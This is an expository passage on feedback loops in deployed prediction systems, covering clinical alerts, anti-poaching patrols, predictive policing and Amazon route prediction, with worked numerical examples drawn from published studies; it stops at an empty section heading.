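Removing treated patients from the training data works only if clinicians choose whom to treat roughly at random. Suppose that 1,000 patients look the same to the model, but 500 have a 60% risk of death and 500 have a 20% risk. Clinicians can see who is sicker and act only on the alerts for those patients, which halves their risk to 30%. The hospital records 250 deaths, or 25%. If engineers remove the treated patients, the recorded risk drops to 20%, even further from the untreated risk of 40%.

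Removing patients from the training data also requires a reliable record of which alerts clinicians acted on. Without one, engineers may have to remove everyone the model flagged, which leaves hardly any high-risk patients to train on.

Adding treatment as an input has a related flaw. In the same example, 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients die, so treatment appears to raise the risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that this often happens in models built for prediction, and that the input can widen the gap between predicted and recorded risk. Vaid and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on the extra input and then did worse on new patients.

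Keeping older data helps, but perhaps not enough. If engineers combine records of 1,000 patients from before the alert, of whom 400 died, with records of 1,000 from after it, of whom 280 died, the recorded risk is 34%. That is still low enough for the model to stop flagging similar patients.

A more thorough fix is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach, which they call prediction under intervention. For the patients in the 40% example, such a model would give two risks, 40% without early treatment and 20% with it. Differences in compliance between wards would then not bias the predictions, provided the records show who got the treatment and what else influenced the decision. Clinicians often act on information that isn't recorded, so Balcarcel and colleagues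 prefer data from randomised trials. Another option is to withhold the score for a randomly chosen hold-out set of patients.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction of danger can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts survival for patients with severe lung failure. Doctors use it to decide who gets ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and these patients die. When the model is retrained on these outcomes, it predicts a 0% chance for this group.

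Overrides can help here. Suppose the machines improve, and 25% of these patients would now survive with ECMO but none without it. If doctors always follow the model, the hospital records no survivors and never discovers the improvement. If they override it for half of the patients, the recorded survival is 12.5%, and the retrained model makes the group eligible again. Any compliance rate below 60% would also restore eligibility. Low compliance preserved a useful alert in the earlier example, whereas here it reveals that a rule is harmful.

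Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient is terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies early. The record appears to confirm the prediction, so retraining on it reinforces the error.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass an accuracy check even when acting on its predictions harms patients. In the paper's example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life, so it keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected lives and lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre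 now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or 20% without. Before the new rule, everyone gets radiotherapy and the AUROC is 0.65. Under the rule, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it, and the AUROC rises to 0.75. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because more of the patients with predicted poor survival now die.

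Successful alerts can make a model appear less accurate. In a hypothetical group, half the patients have a 40% risk of death and are flagged by the model, while the other half have a 10% risk and are not flagged. Without treatment, the model's AUROC is 0.70. If clinicians act on 60% of the alerts, it falls to 0.65, even though 120 fewer patients die for every 1,000 flagged.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a rise or fall in the AUROC means harm. They consider a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one and now always follows the model's rule.

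| Whom the hospital now treats | Treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The table doesn't fit most real hospitals well, because they already treated some patients before adopting the model and follow it only some of the time. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to look back at a model that a hospital adopted without a proper trial. The table still shows that a hospital can't tell from the AUROC alone whether a model is helping.

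Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, adopting it has not affected outcomes, because either treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, since patients given a 40% chance now survive 20% of the time. But if engineers then retrain the model, it will predict 20% and pass the next check, and the harmful rule will stay in place.

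### Measuring a model whose alerts work

A model's measured accuracy can fall because clinicians act on its alerts, and a hospital may wrongly conclude that the model is out of date. Ansari and colleagues simulated clinicians responding to a published model's alerts. The measured AUROC fell sharply as the responses became more frequent and more effective, although the model hadn't changed. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%.

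One proposed correction is to add the prevented outcomes back to the observed rate. Suppose 40% of flagged patients would die without early treatment, and early treatment lowers that risk by 20 percentage points. If clinicians act on 60% of alerts, the death rate falls by 12 points, so the hospital sees 28% of flagged patients die. Adding the 12 points back gives the original 40%.

The correction requires the compliance rate, or more precisely the increase in treatment since the model was introduced. It also requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on knowing every important reason why some patients were treated and others weren't. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether all those reasons are known.

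Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend measuring compliance. They argue that if clinicians usually follow the model and its accuracy seems poor, the alerts may be working. That possibility is a reason to investigate before switching the model off, but a model that flags the wrong patients would also look inaccurate.

The distortion can also affect the choice between models. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows that data from treated patients can make the worse of two models look better. This favours a model that gives high scores to the patients whom treatment helps least, because those patients still have the bad outcome. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but if a hospital treats everyone above a threshold, there are no such patients. If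 staff follow only some of the recommendations, some such patients remain, although they may differ from the treated patients in ways the hospital didn't record.

### Whether the simulations overstate the damage

A label inverts only if the model's prediction is right, the clinician responds by doing something they wouldn't have done anyway, and that action prevents the predicted outcome. It's reasonable to doubt that this happens often enough to matter.

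The best direct evidence comes from CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted patient deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports a clinician survey and chart review covering 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The expected alerts probably changed little, since the clinicians already knew the patients were in danger.

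Colacci and colleagues found that an effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched what they observed. The lowest rate that Vaid and colleagues simulated was 5%, half of that, so it does not overstate the rate, at least at this hospital. The 10% estimate is rough because it is based on 100 alerts and on judgments about what would have happened without them.

Research on hospital readmissions suggests similar rates. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* cites a review in which prevention programmes reduced readmissions by 18% on average. If clinicians acted on half of the correct alerts and achieved the same 18% reduction in those cases, the effective intervention rate would be 9%. Rates of 50% or 75% would require a much better treatment and very high compliance.

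The damage to the model's performance is harder to confirm than the intervention rate. When Colacci and colleagues simulated retraining CHARTwatch, each update changed the AUROC by less than 2%, whereas Vaid and colleagues found a 9.5% loss after one retraining at half the intervention rate. The losses accumulated over successive updates, so a hospital that retrains every few months could still end up with a much worse model. But the objection seems right about the size of the first drop, at least for CHARTwatch.

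Colacci and colleagues also found that it may help to remove every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome before retraining. This should keep the model raising alerts, but it would also exaggerate the risk. For example, if 280 of 1,000 flagged patients die and engineers remove the 720 survivors, every flagged patient left in the data has died. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it could miss much of this error.

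Neither team observed a hospital retraining a live model and then tracked what happened to patients. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, from January 2026, describes a model for predicting death after surgery. Its AUROC fell modestly once it was in use, and clinicians intervened in some cases because of its predictions. But the original data included both outpatients and inpatients, while the later test covered only inpatients, so the fall may have nothing to do with the interventions.

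*Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* discusses the risk of such "flipped" labels and points to an earlier study of pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors were already giving patients with asthma more intensive care before any model was in use. These patients did so well that a model trained on the records learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Testing it on more records of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the patients with asthma in those records had received the extra care too.

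## When outcomes are recorded only where operators go

Ranger patrols can change how much poaching happens, but they also determine which poaching is logged. Poaching continues as before in the squares that rangers skip, but nobody records it. This is selective observation, where outcomes are available only for the places or cases the operator chose to examine.

Correcting for a changed outcome requires knowing what effect the patrol had, while correcting for selective observation requires knowing where the rangers went and how thoroughly they searched. Both problems can affect the same square, and Kong and colleagues separate them by time. In their model, last month's patrols affect whether poachers set snares this month, while this month's patrols affect only whether rangers find them. This is a simplification, since a patrol early in the month can deter poachers later that month.

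Records of finds are often not enough to distinguish the two problems. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* compares two areas of a Ugandan rainforest. In the area with signs, patrols found snares on a smaller share of days in the second year than in the first, while the area without signs showed no clear change. The signs may have deterred poachers, or poachers who read them may have started hiding their snares better.

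### Eighty planned visits and fifty real ones

Suppose the north and south of a park are equally dangerous, and rangers find a snare on 30% of visits to either area. A program recommends 80 visits to the north and 20 to the south, but the rangers make 50 visits to each.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Planned visits | 80 | 20 |
| Actual visits | 50 | 50 |
| Snares found | 15 | 15 |
| Snares per planned visit | 0.19 | 0.75 |
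| Snares per actual visit | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An engineer who divides by planned visits will conclude that the south is four times as dangerous as the north, and the next plan will send most patrols south. Dividing by actual visits gives the right answer.

If the rangers had followed the plan, they would have found 24 snares in the north and 6 in the south, and both calculations would have given 0.30. A team that tests its software while compliance is high could therefore miss the mistake.

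Counting actual visits isn't always enough, because rangers may go where they expect to find snares. Suppose they found 6 snares on 20 routine visits to the south and 18 on the other 30, which were detours to follow fresh tracks. The south now averages 0.48 snares per visit (24 in 50), although the rate for routine visits is still only 0.30. To correct this, the log would have to show which visits were detours and what prompted them.

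No calculation can produce a rate for an area with no visits. Xu and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a type of model that estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its predictions for Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda are least certain in the southeast, where rangers have rarely patrolled, partly because that area has few large mammals and no patrol posts.

Their patrol planner then lowers the value of uncertain squares. Suppose two squares each have a 20% predicted chance of a find, but one has an uncertainty score of 0.1 and the other 0.8. At the planner's most cautious setting, the first is worth 0.18 and the second 0.04. Rangers who follow this plan will keep avoiding the places with the least data. Xu and colleagues point out that planners could also use the uncertainty map to send patrols to those places.

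### How little an empty record proves

Missed snares create one-sided noise: they make some empty records wrong, while records of finds remain reliable.

*Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018) measured how often searchers miss snares. Teams placed 115 harmless replicas made of plastic string in 22 one-kilometre squares of a Cambodian forest. Two other teams then searched each square separately, walking about two kilometres each time. On average, a search found 20% of the replicas, and both teams missed 80 of the 115.

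Ordinary patrols may find a smaller share of the snares, because the search teams included local assistants, many of them chosen for their experience of hunting with snares, and their only task was to look for snares. Detection also varied with the terrain. Searches found 26% of the snares in dense evergreen forest and 15% in more open forest, although the researchers had expected dense forest to hide more.

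Searching again helps less than one might expect. The two teams found 35 replicas between them, 11 of which were found by both. If every replica had been equally easy to find, they would have found about 41, with about 5 found by both. Some replicas were probably much easier to spot than others, so the second search mostly found the easy ones again.

Suppose a square has a 50% chance of containing one snare, and each search would find it 20% of the time. After one empty search, the chance that there is a snare is still 44%. After three, it is 34%, and even that assumes the searches are independent. An empty record is stronger evidence against many snares than against one. With five snares, each found independently 20% of the time, a search has a 67% chance of finding at least one.

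Longer patrols generally find snares in more squares, but in the Ugandan study of warning signs, search effort didn't predict whether patrols found any snares. This suggests that effort is an imperfect measure of how reliable a record of no snares is, though the analysis covered only two areas and doesn't show that effort is irrelevant.

### Filtering empty records by patrol effort

The PAWS team's response is iWare-E (imperfect observation-aware ensemble), which combines the predictions of several models. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of the team's work, describes it as having a different classifier for each level of patrol effort.

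The method sets a series of thresholds for the distance patrolled in a square. For each threshold, engineers remove the empty records where the distance patrolled was below it, keep every record of a find, and train a classifier on what remains. The original version used 16 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 7.5 kilometres. Xu and colleagues instead chose thresholds that gave each classifier a similar amount of data, and used tests on held-back records to set each classifier's weight.

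Suppose 30% of squares contain snares. Rangers find snares in 6 of 100 lightly patrolled squares and 18 of 100 heavily patrolled ones. A classifier trained on all 200 records would estimate a 12% risk. If engineers remove the 94 empty records from light patrols, 24 of the remaining 106 records are finds, and the estimate rises to 23%, much closer to the true 30%.

But the filter can exaggerate risk. If all the lightly patrolled squares are in the southeast, the filtered data contain six southeastern squares, all with snares. A classifier trained on these data could predict a snare in every southeastern square. The other classifiers in the ensemble reduce this error because they are trained on more of the empty records.

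Xu and colleagues report that iWare-E raised the AUROC by 0.10 on average across their datasets. This is a substantial gain, but the test records, like the training records, leave out snares that rangers missed. The result shows that the method better predicts where rangers will find something, which isn't quite the same as where poachers have been. Their risk maps likewise show the chance that poachers attack a square and rangers detect the attack. The maps are useful for planning patrols that remove snares, but a square can look safe on them because its snares are hard to find.

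Kong and colleagues keep the doubtful records and estimate the chance of a miss. Their approach comes from ecology, where researchers use "occupancy models" to study animals that are easy to overlook. If r is the chance that a square contains snares this month and p is the chance that one visit detects them, the probability that three visits all find nothing is

(1 − r) + r × (1 − p)³

The first part covers squares without snares, and the second covers squares with snares that rangers missed three times. In the model, p depends on the terrain and the effort put into each visit.

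The full model predicts poaching better than its competitors in two Ugandan parks, but Kong and colleagues gave all the competing methods a detection component too, so the result isn't evidence for the occupancy approach. An earlier PAWS model that accounted for missed snares was too complex to work well in practice, and decision trees that didn't account for them made more accurate predictions.

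The choice of training data can also reintroduce selective observation. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), which plans patrols against poachers, treats the number of detected incidents as the poachers' behaviour and builds its training data around the 20 squares with the most recorded poaching each month. Kong and colleagues correct for missed snares but also start from the 20 squares with the highest counts, so a dangerous square that rangers never visit can enter their data only if it is close to one where rangers found something.

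### Patrol tracks drawn from half-hourly points

All of these corrections require a good measure of patrol effort, but joining half-hourly GPS points gives only a rough one. A patrol walking at three kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres between points, so it can cross a whole square without recording a point there. If the rangers walk round a hill, a straight line between their points can run over the top. The squares on the hill are then recorded as searched with nothing found, and the rangers' effort in the squares they did search is not recorded.

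An error like this can defeat the iWare-E filter, because a few false tracks across the same hill would make the hill's empty records look well supported. Filling the gaps with the recommended route would be no better, because rangers leave that route most often where the terrain makes it hard to follow.

The problem is worse in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, where rangers travel by motorbike. At 20 kilometres an hour, they would cover 10 kilometres between points and see less along the way. Recorded effort in Srepok averages 3.96 kilometres per square, more than twice the 1.75 kilometres in Murchison Falls, yet only 0.36% of Srepok's records contain a find, compared with 14.3% in Murchison Falls. Poaching levels and record-keeping periods differ between the parks, but Srepok has plenty of snares, and rangers removed more than 1,000 in one month of field tests. A kilometre patrolled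 by motorbike is probably much weaker evidence of whether poaching occurs in an area than a kilometre patrolled on foot.

Xu and colleagues note that even snares rangers have just found can go unrecorded, because rangers who hear a poacher in the distance may give chase and lose the chance to record them. The square then appears empty in the data because the rangers were close to a poacher.

### An urn model of police patrols

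Police software can create a feedback loop, because the crimes officers find affect where it sends them next. PredPol, a commercial program, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in the same area, and the effect fades with time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that police officers, unlike seismographs, are not everywhere, so they don't detect every crime the way seismographs detect every earthquake.

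Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse the loop with a simple model. A city has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball, send the officer to the matching area, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

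The model rests on several assumptions, some of which favor the software. The officer always goes to the chosen area and finds crime there at its true rate. The only data are counts of crimes, and at first all of them come from the officer's patrols. Ensign and colleagues count the system as successful if each area's share of police matches its share of crime.

If the areas have equal crime rates, the software never learns this. The share of patrols sent to A settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends almost every patrol to A.

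If the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of patrols but ends up with 100%.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. Each colour grows in proportion to its number of balls multiplied by its crime rate, so when the number of black balls grows by a factor of G, the number of red balls grows by a factor of about G^(10/11). Starting from equal numbers, the black balls would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before B got 90% of patrols. In any real city, a difference in crime rates this small matters far less than which crimes the officer happens to find early on.

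Patrols concentrate in one area sooner when the areas differ more and when old balls leave the urn faster. Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with data for Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. One area had 609 past incidents and another had 7, but estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first area should therefore have got 61% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them in simulations of 1,000 days in which 1% of the balls disappeared each day.

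Later simulations also assume that crimes are more likely to be discovered where the software sends police. *FairSense* (2025) makes discovery more likely near predicted hotspots. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates Baltimore and finds that police are spread less evenly across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. Since crime may also be concentrated, concentrating patrols is a mistake only when they are more concentrated than the crime.

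### Discarding crimes from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover. They discard a larger share of the records from areas that police were more likely to visit.

Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, finding 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. With this correction, the software in the urn model learns the true ratio of crime rates.

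It also discards 82 of the 100 records. A standard method in survey statistics instead keeps them all and weights each by one divided by the probability of a visit. The 90 crimes in A then count as 100, and so do the 10 in B. The estimate for B is still less reliable, because it depends on only 10 crimes.

The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so police could apply it without access to a commercial program's code. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's prediction model through 300 simulated years. Its predictions varied wildly from one run to another and didn't settle at the right rates. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

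### When officers follow only some of the recommendations

The officer in the urn model always follows the software's recommendations, but the mathematical result that Ensign and colleagues use also covers an officer who follows them only some of the time. That officer's visits are a mixture of baseline practice and the software's recommendations, which are distributed in proportion to each area's share of the balls.

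Officers who ignore a recommendation might choose an area at random or prefer the one they know. The table shows B's eventual share of recorded crime when the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. This share is also how often the software recommends B. The correct share is 52%.

| Compliance rate | Officers otherwise split visits evenly | Officers otherwise go to A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
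| 90% | 70% | 43% |
| 50% | 55% | 23% |
| 0% | 52% | 22% |

Random deviation helps because it keeps sending officers to both areas. Even 10% non-compliance prevents the runaway, and at 50% non-compliance the software is off by only about 3 percentage points.

Deviating towards a familiar area also prevents the runaway, but it adds its own bias. At 50% compliance, the software recommends the more dangerous area only 23% of the time. The 43% in the row above is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel out.

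The effect of habit is clearest when both areas have the same crime rate. At any compliance rate below 100%, the software eventually recommends each area as often as officers would have gone there without it. If they would have chosen A 80% of the time, 80% of its recommendations will be for A. The officers may then take the match with their own habits as a sign that the software works.

High compliance slows this process. The number of recorded crimes must grow fourfold at 50% compliance, but about a thousandfold at 90%, to halve the distance between the software's current split and its eventual one. A department whose officers nearly always follow the software may therefore be stuck with any imbalance in its original data.

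Partial compliance also affects the correction, which must use the probability that officers actually visited an area. Suppose again that both areas have a 10% crime rate. The software recommends A on 90% of days, but officers comply half the time and otherwise split their visits evenly, so they visit A on 70% of days. In 1,000 days they find 70 crimes in A and 30 in B.

If engineers use the recommended 90%, they keep 7 crimes from A and 27 from B, and B appears almost four times as dangerous. If they use the actual 70%, they keep 21 from each. Using the recommended figure is the same mistake as dividing by planned visits in the park.

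Knowing where officers went still isn't enough to correct the data if they notice more crime on familiar streets or record more of what they see there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if the crimes officers discover don't reflect true crime rates.

### Crimes that residents report

One objection to the urn model is that police learn about many crimes from victims, who can call whether or not a patrol is nearby. The loop should matter much less for burglary, which victims often report, than for drug offences, which officers mostly have to find themselves.

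Ensign and colleagues reply that crime reports weaken the feedback without removing it. They add reported crimes from both areas to the urn every day, wherever the officer goes. The area with more patrols still gets extra records from crimes that officers discover, so its share remains too high.

The size of this error depends on the mix of reported and discovered crimes. If the two have equal weight, the urn with 10% and 11% crime rates gives B about 54% of patrols instead of the correct 52%. For the two Oakland areas, the larger share is about 66% instead of 61%. The objection is therefore largely right about the urn, because reports reduce a complete runaway to an error of a few percentage points. But in simulations of PredPol itself, Ensign and colleagues found that the program seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

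The calculation also assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally often. Suppose the areas have the same amount of crime, but residents report 60% of it in A and 30% in B. Software that uses only these reports will send two thirds of patrols to A, even without feedback from patrols. The correction can't fix this either, because it doesn't adjust reported crimes.

Residents' crime reports may also depend on patrols. A resident might tell a passing officer about a theft that didn't seem worth a phone call, or stop calling if police never come. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols don't affect reporting, and suspect that this assumption makes their results look better than they should.

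### Why an operator may never learn whether the machine is right

Operators' own decisions also determine which outcomes they learn from. A ranger who skips a recommended valley doesn't find out whether there were snares in it, and so learns nothing about the program's accuracy from that decision. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses this problem using a doctor who decides, with advice from a machine, whether to perform biopsies.

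The doctor wants to know whether the machine's judgment is better than their own. In each case, the doctor combines the machine's advice with their own opinion, giving the advice more weight the more they trust the machine. A biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, but without one the doctor learns nothing and their trust stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

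Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. A good machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without, while a poor machine does so for 70% and 30%. The doctor knows these figures but not which machine the hospital has.

If the machine is good and the doctor follows it completely, 45 biopsies find cancer and 95 don't. Each cancer found multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, but each unnecessary biopsy divides them by three. The doctor therefore loses trust in a good machine. The 855 healthy patients whom the machine correctly spared a biopsy would have more than made up for this, but the doctor never checks them.

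As trust falls, the doctor goes back to their own judgment and performs some biopsies that the machine advised against. Many of these find no cancer, so the doctor starts to trust the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if few enough patients need a biopsy, so the doctor keeps overruling the machine without ever giving up on it. With these numbers, the threshold is about 33% of patients.

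Conversely, a doctor who trusts a poor machine may become permanently convinced that it is good if more than about 65% of patients have cancer. Most of the machine's biopsy recommendations are then right simply because most patients need one, and the doctor doesn't biopsy the patients it misses.

These results can explain persistent overrides without assuming that operators dislike machines. They also mean that long experience with a system doesn't guarantee a sound opinion of it. A doctor who always decides alone, and only afterwards compares the machine's advice with the biopsy results, eventually learns which machine it is. The doctor may not learn this if the advice influences which patients the doctor checks.

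The doctor in this model overlooks how often the machine recommends a biopsy. The good machine recommends 140 biopsies per 1,000 patients and the poor one recommends 320, so the doctor could tell them apart by counting recommendations, without doing any biopsies. Real hospitals can count recommendations too, but they rarely know in advance how many to expect from a good or a poor system.

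## Treating overrides as lessons for the system

If operators often have good reasons to reject advice, it seems sensible to train the system on their rejections. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The operator knows something the system doesn't.
2. The override expresses that knowledge.
3. Training on overrides therefore improves the advice.

Operators who override a recommendation often have information that the system lacks. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) quotes Amazon's account of what its delivery drivers know, including which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops they can serve together. But operators also override advice when they have no extra information. In the sepsis study, clinicians rejected advice from a model that had roughly the same information as they did.

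The second step is weaker, because people also override advice when they are rushed, distrustful or inexperienced. The conclusion can be false even if the first two steps are true. The system may learn something else from the record, or it may correctly learn what the operator wants when the organisation wants something different.

### Imitating Amazon's drivers

The simplest way to learn from operators is to predict what they will do and then recommend it. In the 2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, organised by Amazon and MIT, teams tried the first step by predicting what delivery drivers would do.

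The training data cover 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. For each route, the data include the order of stops, the travel time between every pair of stops, the parcels, any promised delivery times and a zone code for each stop. According to Merchán and colleagues, Amazon also rated each route using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. It rated 2,718 routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low.

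The teams then had to predict the order of stops on about 3,000 other routes, all rated high. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final round.

A prediction that matches the driver's sequence exactly scores 0, and higher scores are worse. The score multiplies two measures. The first is sequence deviation:

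SD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ(|gᵢ − gᵢ₋₁| − 1)

Here n is the number of stops, and gᵢ is the position in the driver's route of the program's i-th stop. The depot has position 0. If a program swaps the second and third of five stops, the positions are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two of the steps skip one stop each, so the sum is 2 and the deviation is 0.2.

This measure is close to zero for a route driven backwards (only 0.014 for 148 stops), because neighbouring stops are still neighbours. The second measure is the average travel time involved in each edit needed to turn one sequence into the other, so it is larger when the mismatched stops are far apart. Neither shows whether the predicted route is quick, cheap or safe.

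### What the winning program learned

Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the $100,000 top prize. They started with the quickest route and added rules they found in the drivers' sequences. The table shows how the score improved on 1,107 highly rated training routes.

| Rules the program followed | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.915 |
| Take the quickest route | 0.070 |
| Also finish each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
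| Also group zones with similar codes | 0.038 |
| Also follow the zone order of one similar past route | 0.027 |
| Also visit grouped zones in the order of their codes | 0.020 |

A route has about 20 zones with seven stops in each. Zone codes look like "A-2.3D", and drivers tended to follow them in sequence. One driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. When Cook and colleagues gave the program the driver's actual zone order, the score fell to 0.005, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting that order.

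Other leading teams used similar patterns. The second- and third-placed teams multiplied the travel times between certain zones so the program would be less likely to choose those links. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict the next zone code from the previous ones, much like predicting the next word in a sentence. Their model scored 0.0374 in the final evaluation, against the winners' 0.0248.

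### Drivers' knowledge or Amazon's plan

Amazon drew the zones, and its software gave each driver a planned route to adjust. The public data don't include those planned routes. Cook and colleagues think the large-scale patterns probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the small adjustments from drivers. If so, the programs scored well mostly by learning what an earlier program had recommended.

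The model built by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. The same zone code can refer to places in different cities. For example, "A-1.2D" has a longitude of about −118 on one route and −122 on another, which would fit Los Angeles and Seattle. Wu and colleagues treated these as the same zone and found that training a separate model for each location made little difference. Knowing where to park in Los Angeles doesn't help a driver in Seattle, so their model must have learned mainly how the codes follow one another.

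The winning program did learn something about particular places, since following one past route from the same depot improved its score from 0.038 to 0.027. But Amazon's software may simply have planned the same area in a similar way each time. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues, 2021) also points out that seeing a planned route probably influences the order a driver chooses. Ghosh and colleagues found that past routes were most useful for predicting the first zone. Near the end of a route, it was better to ignore them and consider only the time needed to return to the depot.

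The data showed very little about individual streets, because few stops appear on more than one route and Amazon altered the coordinates to protect privacy. Much of what drivers know about parking and awkward roads therefore could not be learned from the data, even though that knowledge was the reason for learning from drivers.

A system that imitates drivers also copies their lapses. On the 1,107 routes, drivers missed 647 promised delivery times out of 163,177 stops. Cook and colleagues could produce routes with no missed times, but adding this requirement to their best program made its score significantly worse. Missed times were rare, so the practical effect is small, but a contest that rewards resemblance to drivers' routes gives teams no reason to prevent them.

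### Inferring drivers' hidden costs

Inverse optimisation is an attempt to learn why drivers choose their routes, rather than copy the sequences of places they visit. Ordinary route planning uses the cost of each link between places to find the route with the lowest total cost, whereas inverse optimisation starts with the driver's route and looks for link costs that would give it the lowest total.

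Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, apply this to the zones in the Amazon data. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the cost of each link to the straight-line distance between the two zones.
2. Find the cheapest route through the zones that a driver visited.
3. Compare it with the driver's route.
4. Lower the cost of links that only the driver used, and raise the cost of links that only the computed route used.
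5. Repeat with the next route, going through the whole dataset five times.

In step 2, the algorithm temporarily raises the weights of the links on the driver's route and lowers the weights of all others. The driver's route must therefore have the lowest total weight by a clear margin before the algorithm stops adjusting the weights.

Suppose a driver leaves a depot to visit zones A, B and C. The link costs are 4 for depot–A, 5 for depot–B, 4 for depot–C, 3 for A–B, 5 for A–C and 3 for B–C. The lowest-cost route is depot–A–B–C–depot, at 14, but the driver takes depot–A–C–B–depot, at 17. For simplicity, this example ignores the margin and changes costs by 1 at a time. The algorithm lowers A–C and depot–B to 4, and raises A–B to 4 and depot–C to 5. The driver's route now has the lowest cost, at 15, while the original route costs 16.

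Raising the cost of A–B from 3 to 7 and leaving the rest alone also makes the driver's route the cheapest. That would mean the driver strongly dislikes one road, whereas the first set of costs implies mild feelings about four. We can't tell from one route which explanation is right, but more routes would narrow the possibilities.

The method also assumes that drivers chose their routes. If a driver took a detour because a road was closed, the algorithm treats the closed road as one the driver dislikes. If the driver followed Amazon's plan, the algorithm learns how Amazon's software chooses routes rather than what the driver prefers.

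A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th in the contest. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues then modified the algorithm and penalised routes that broke the patterns in the zone codes. This version scored 0.0302, which would have placed second. With only 20% of the training data, it scored 0.0334. Inverse optimisation can therefore predict routes well, but part of the improvement came from zone codes that the other teams also used.

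### When drivers prefer a slower route

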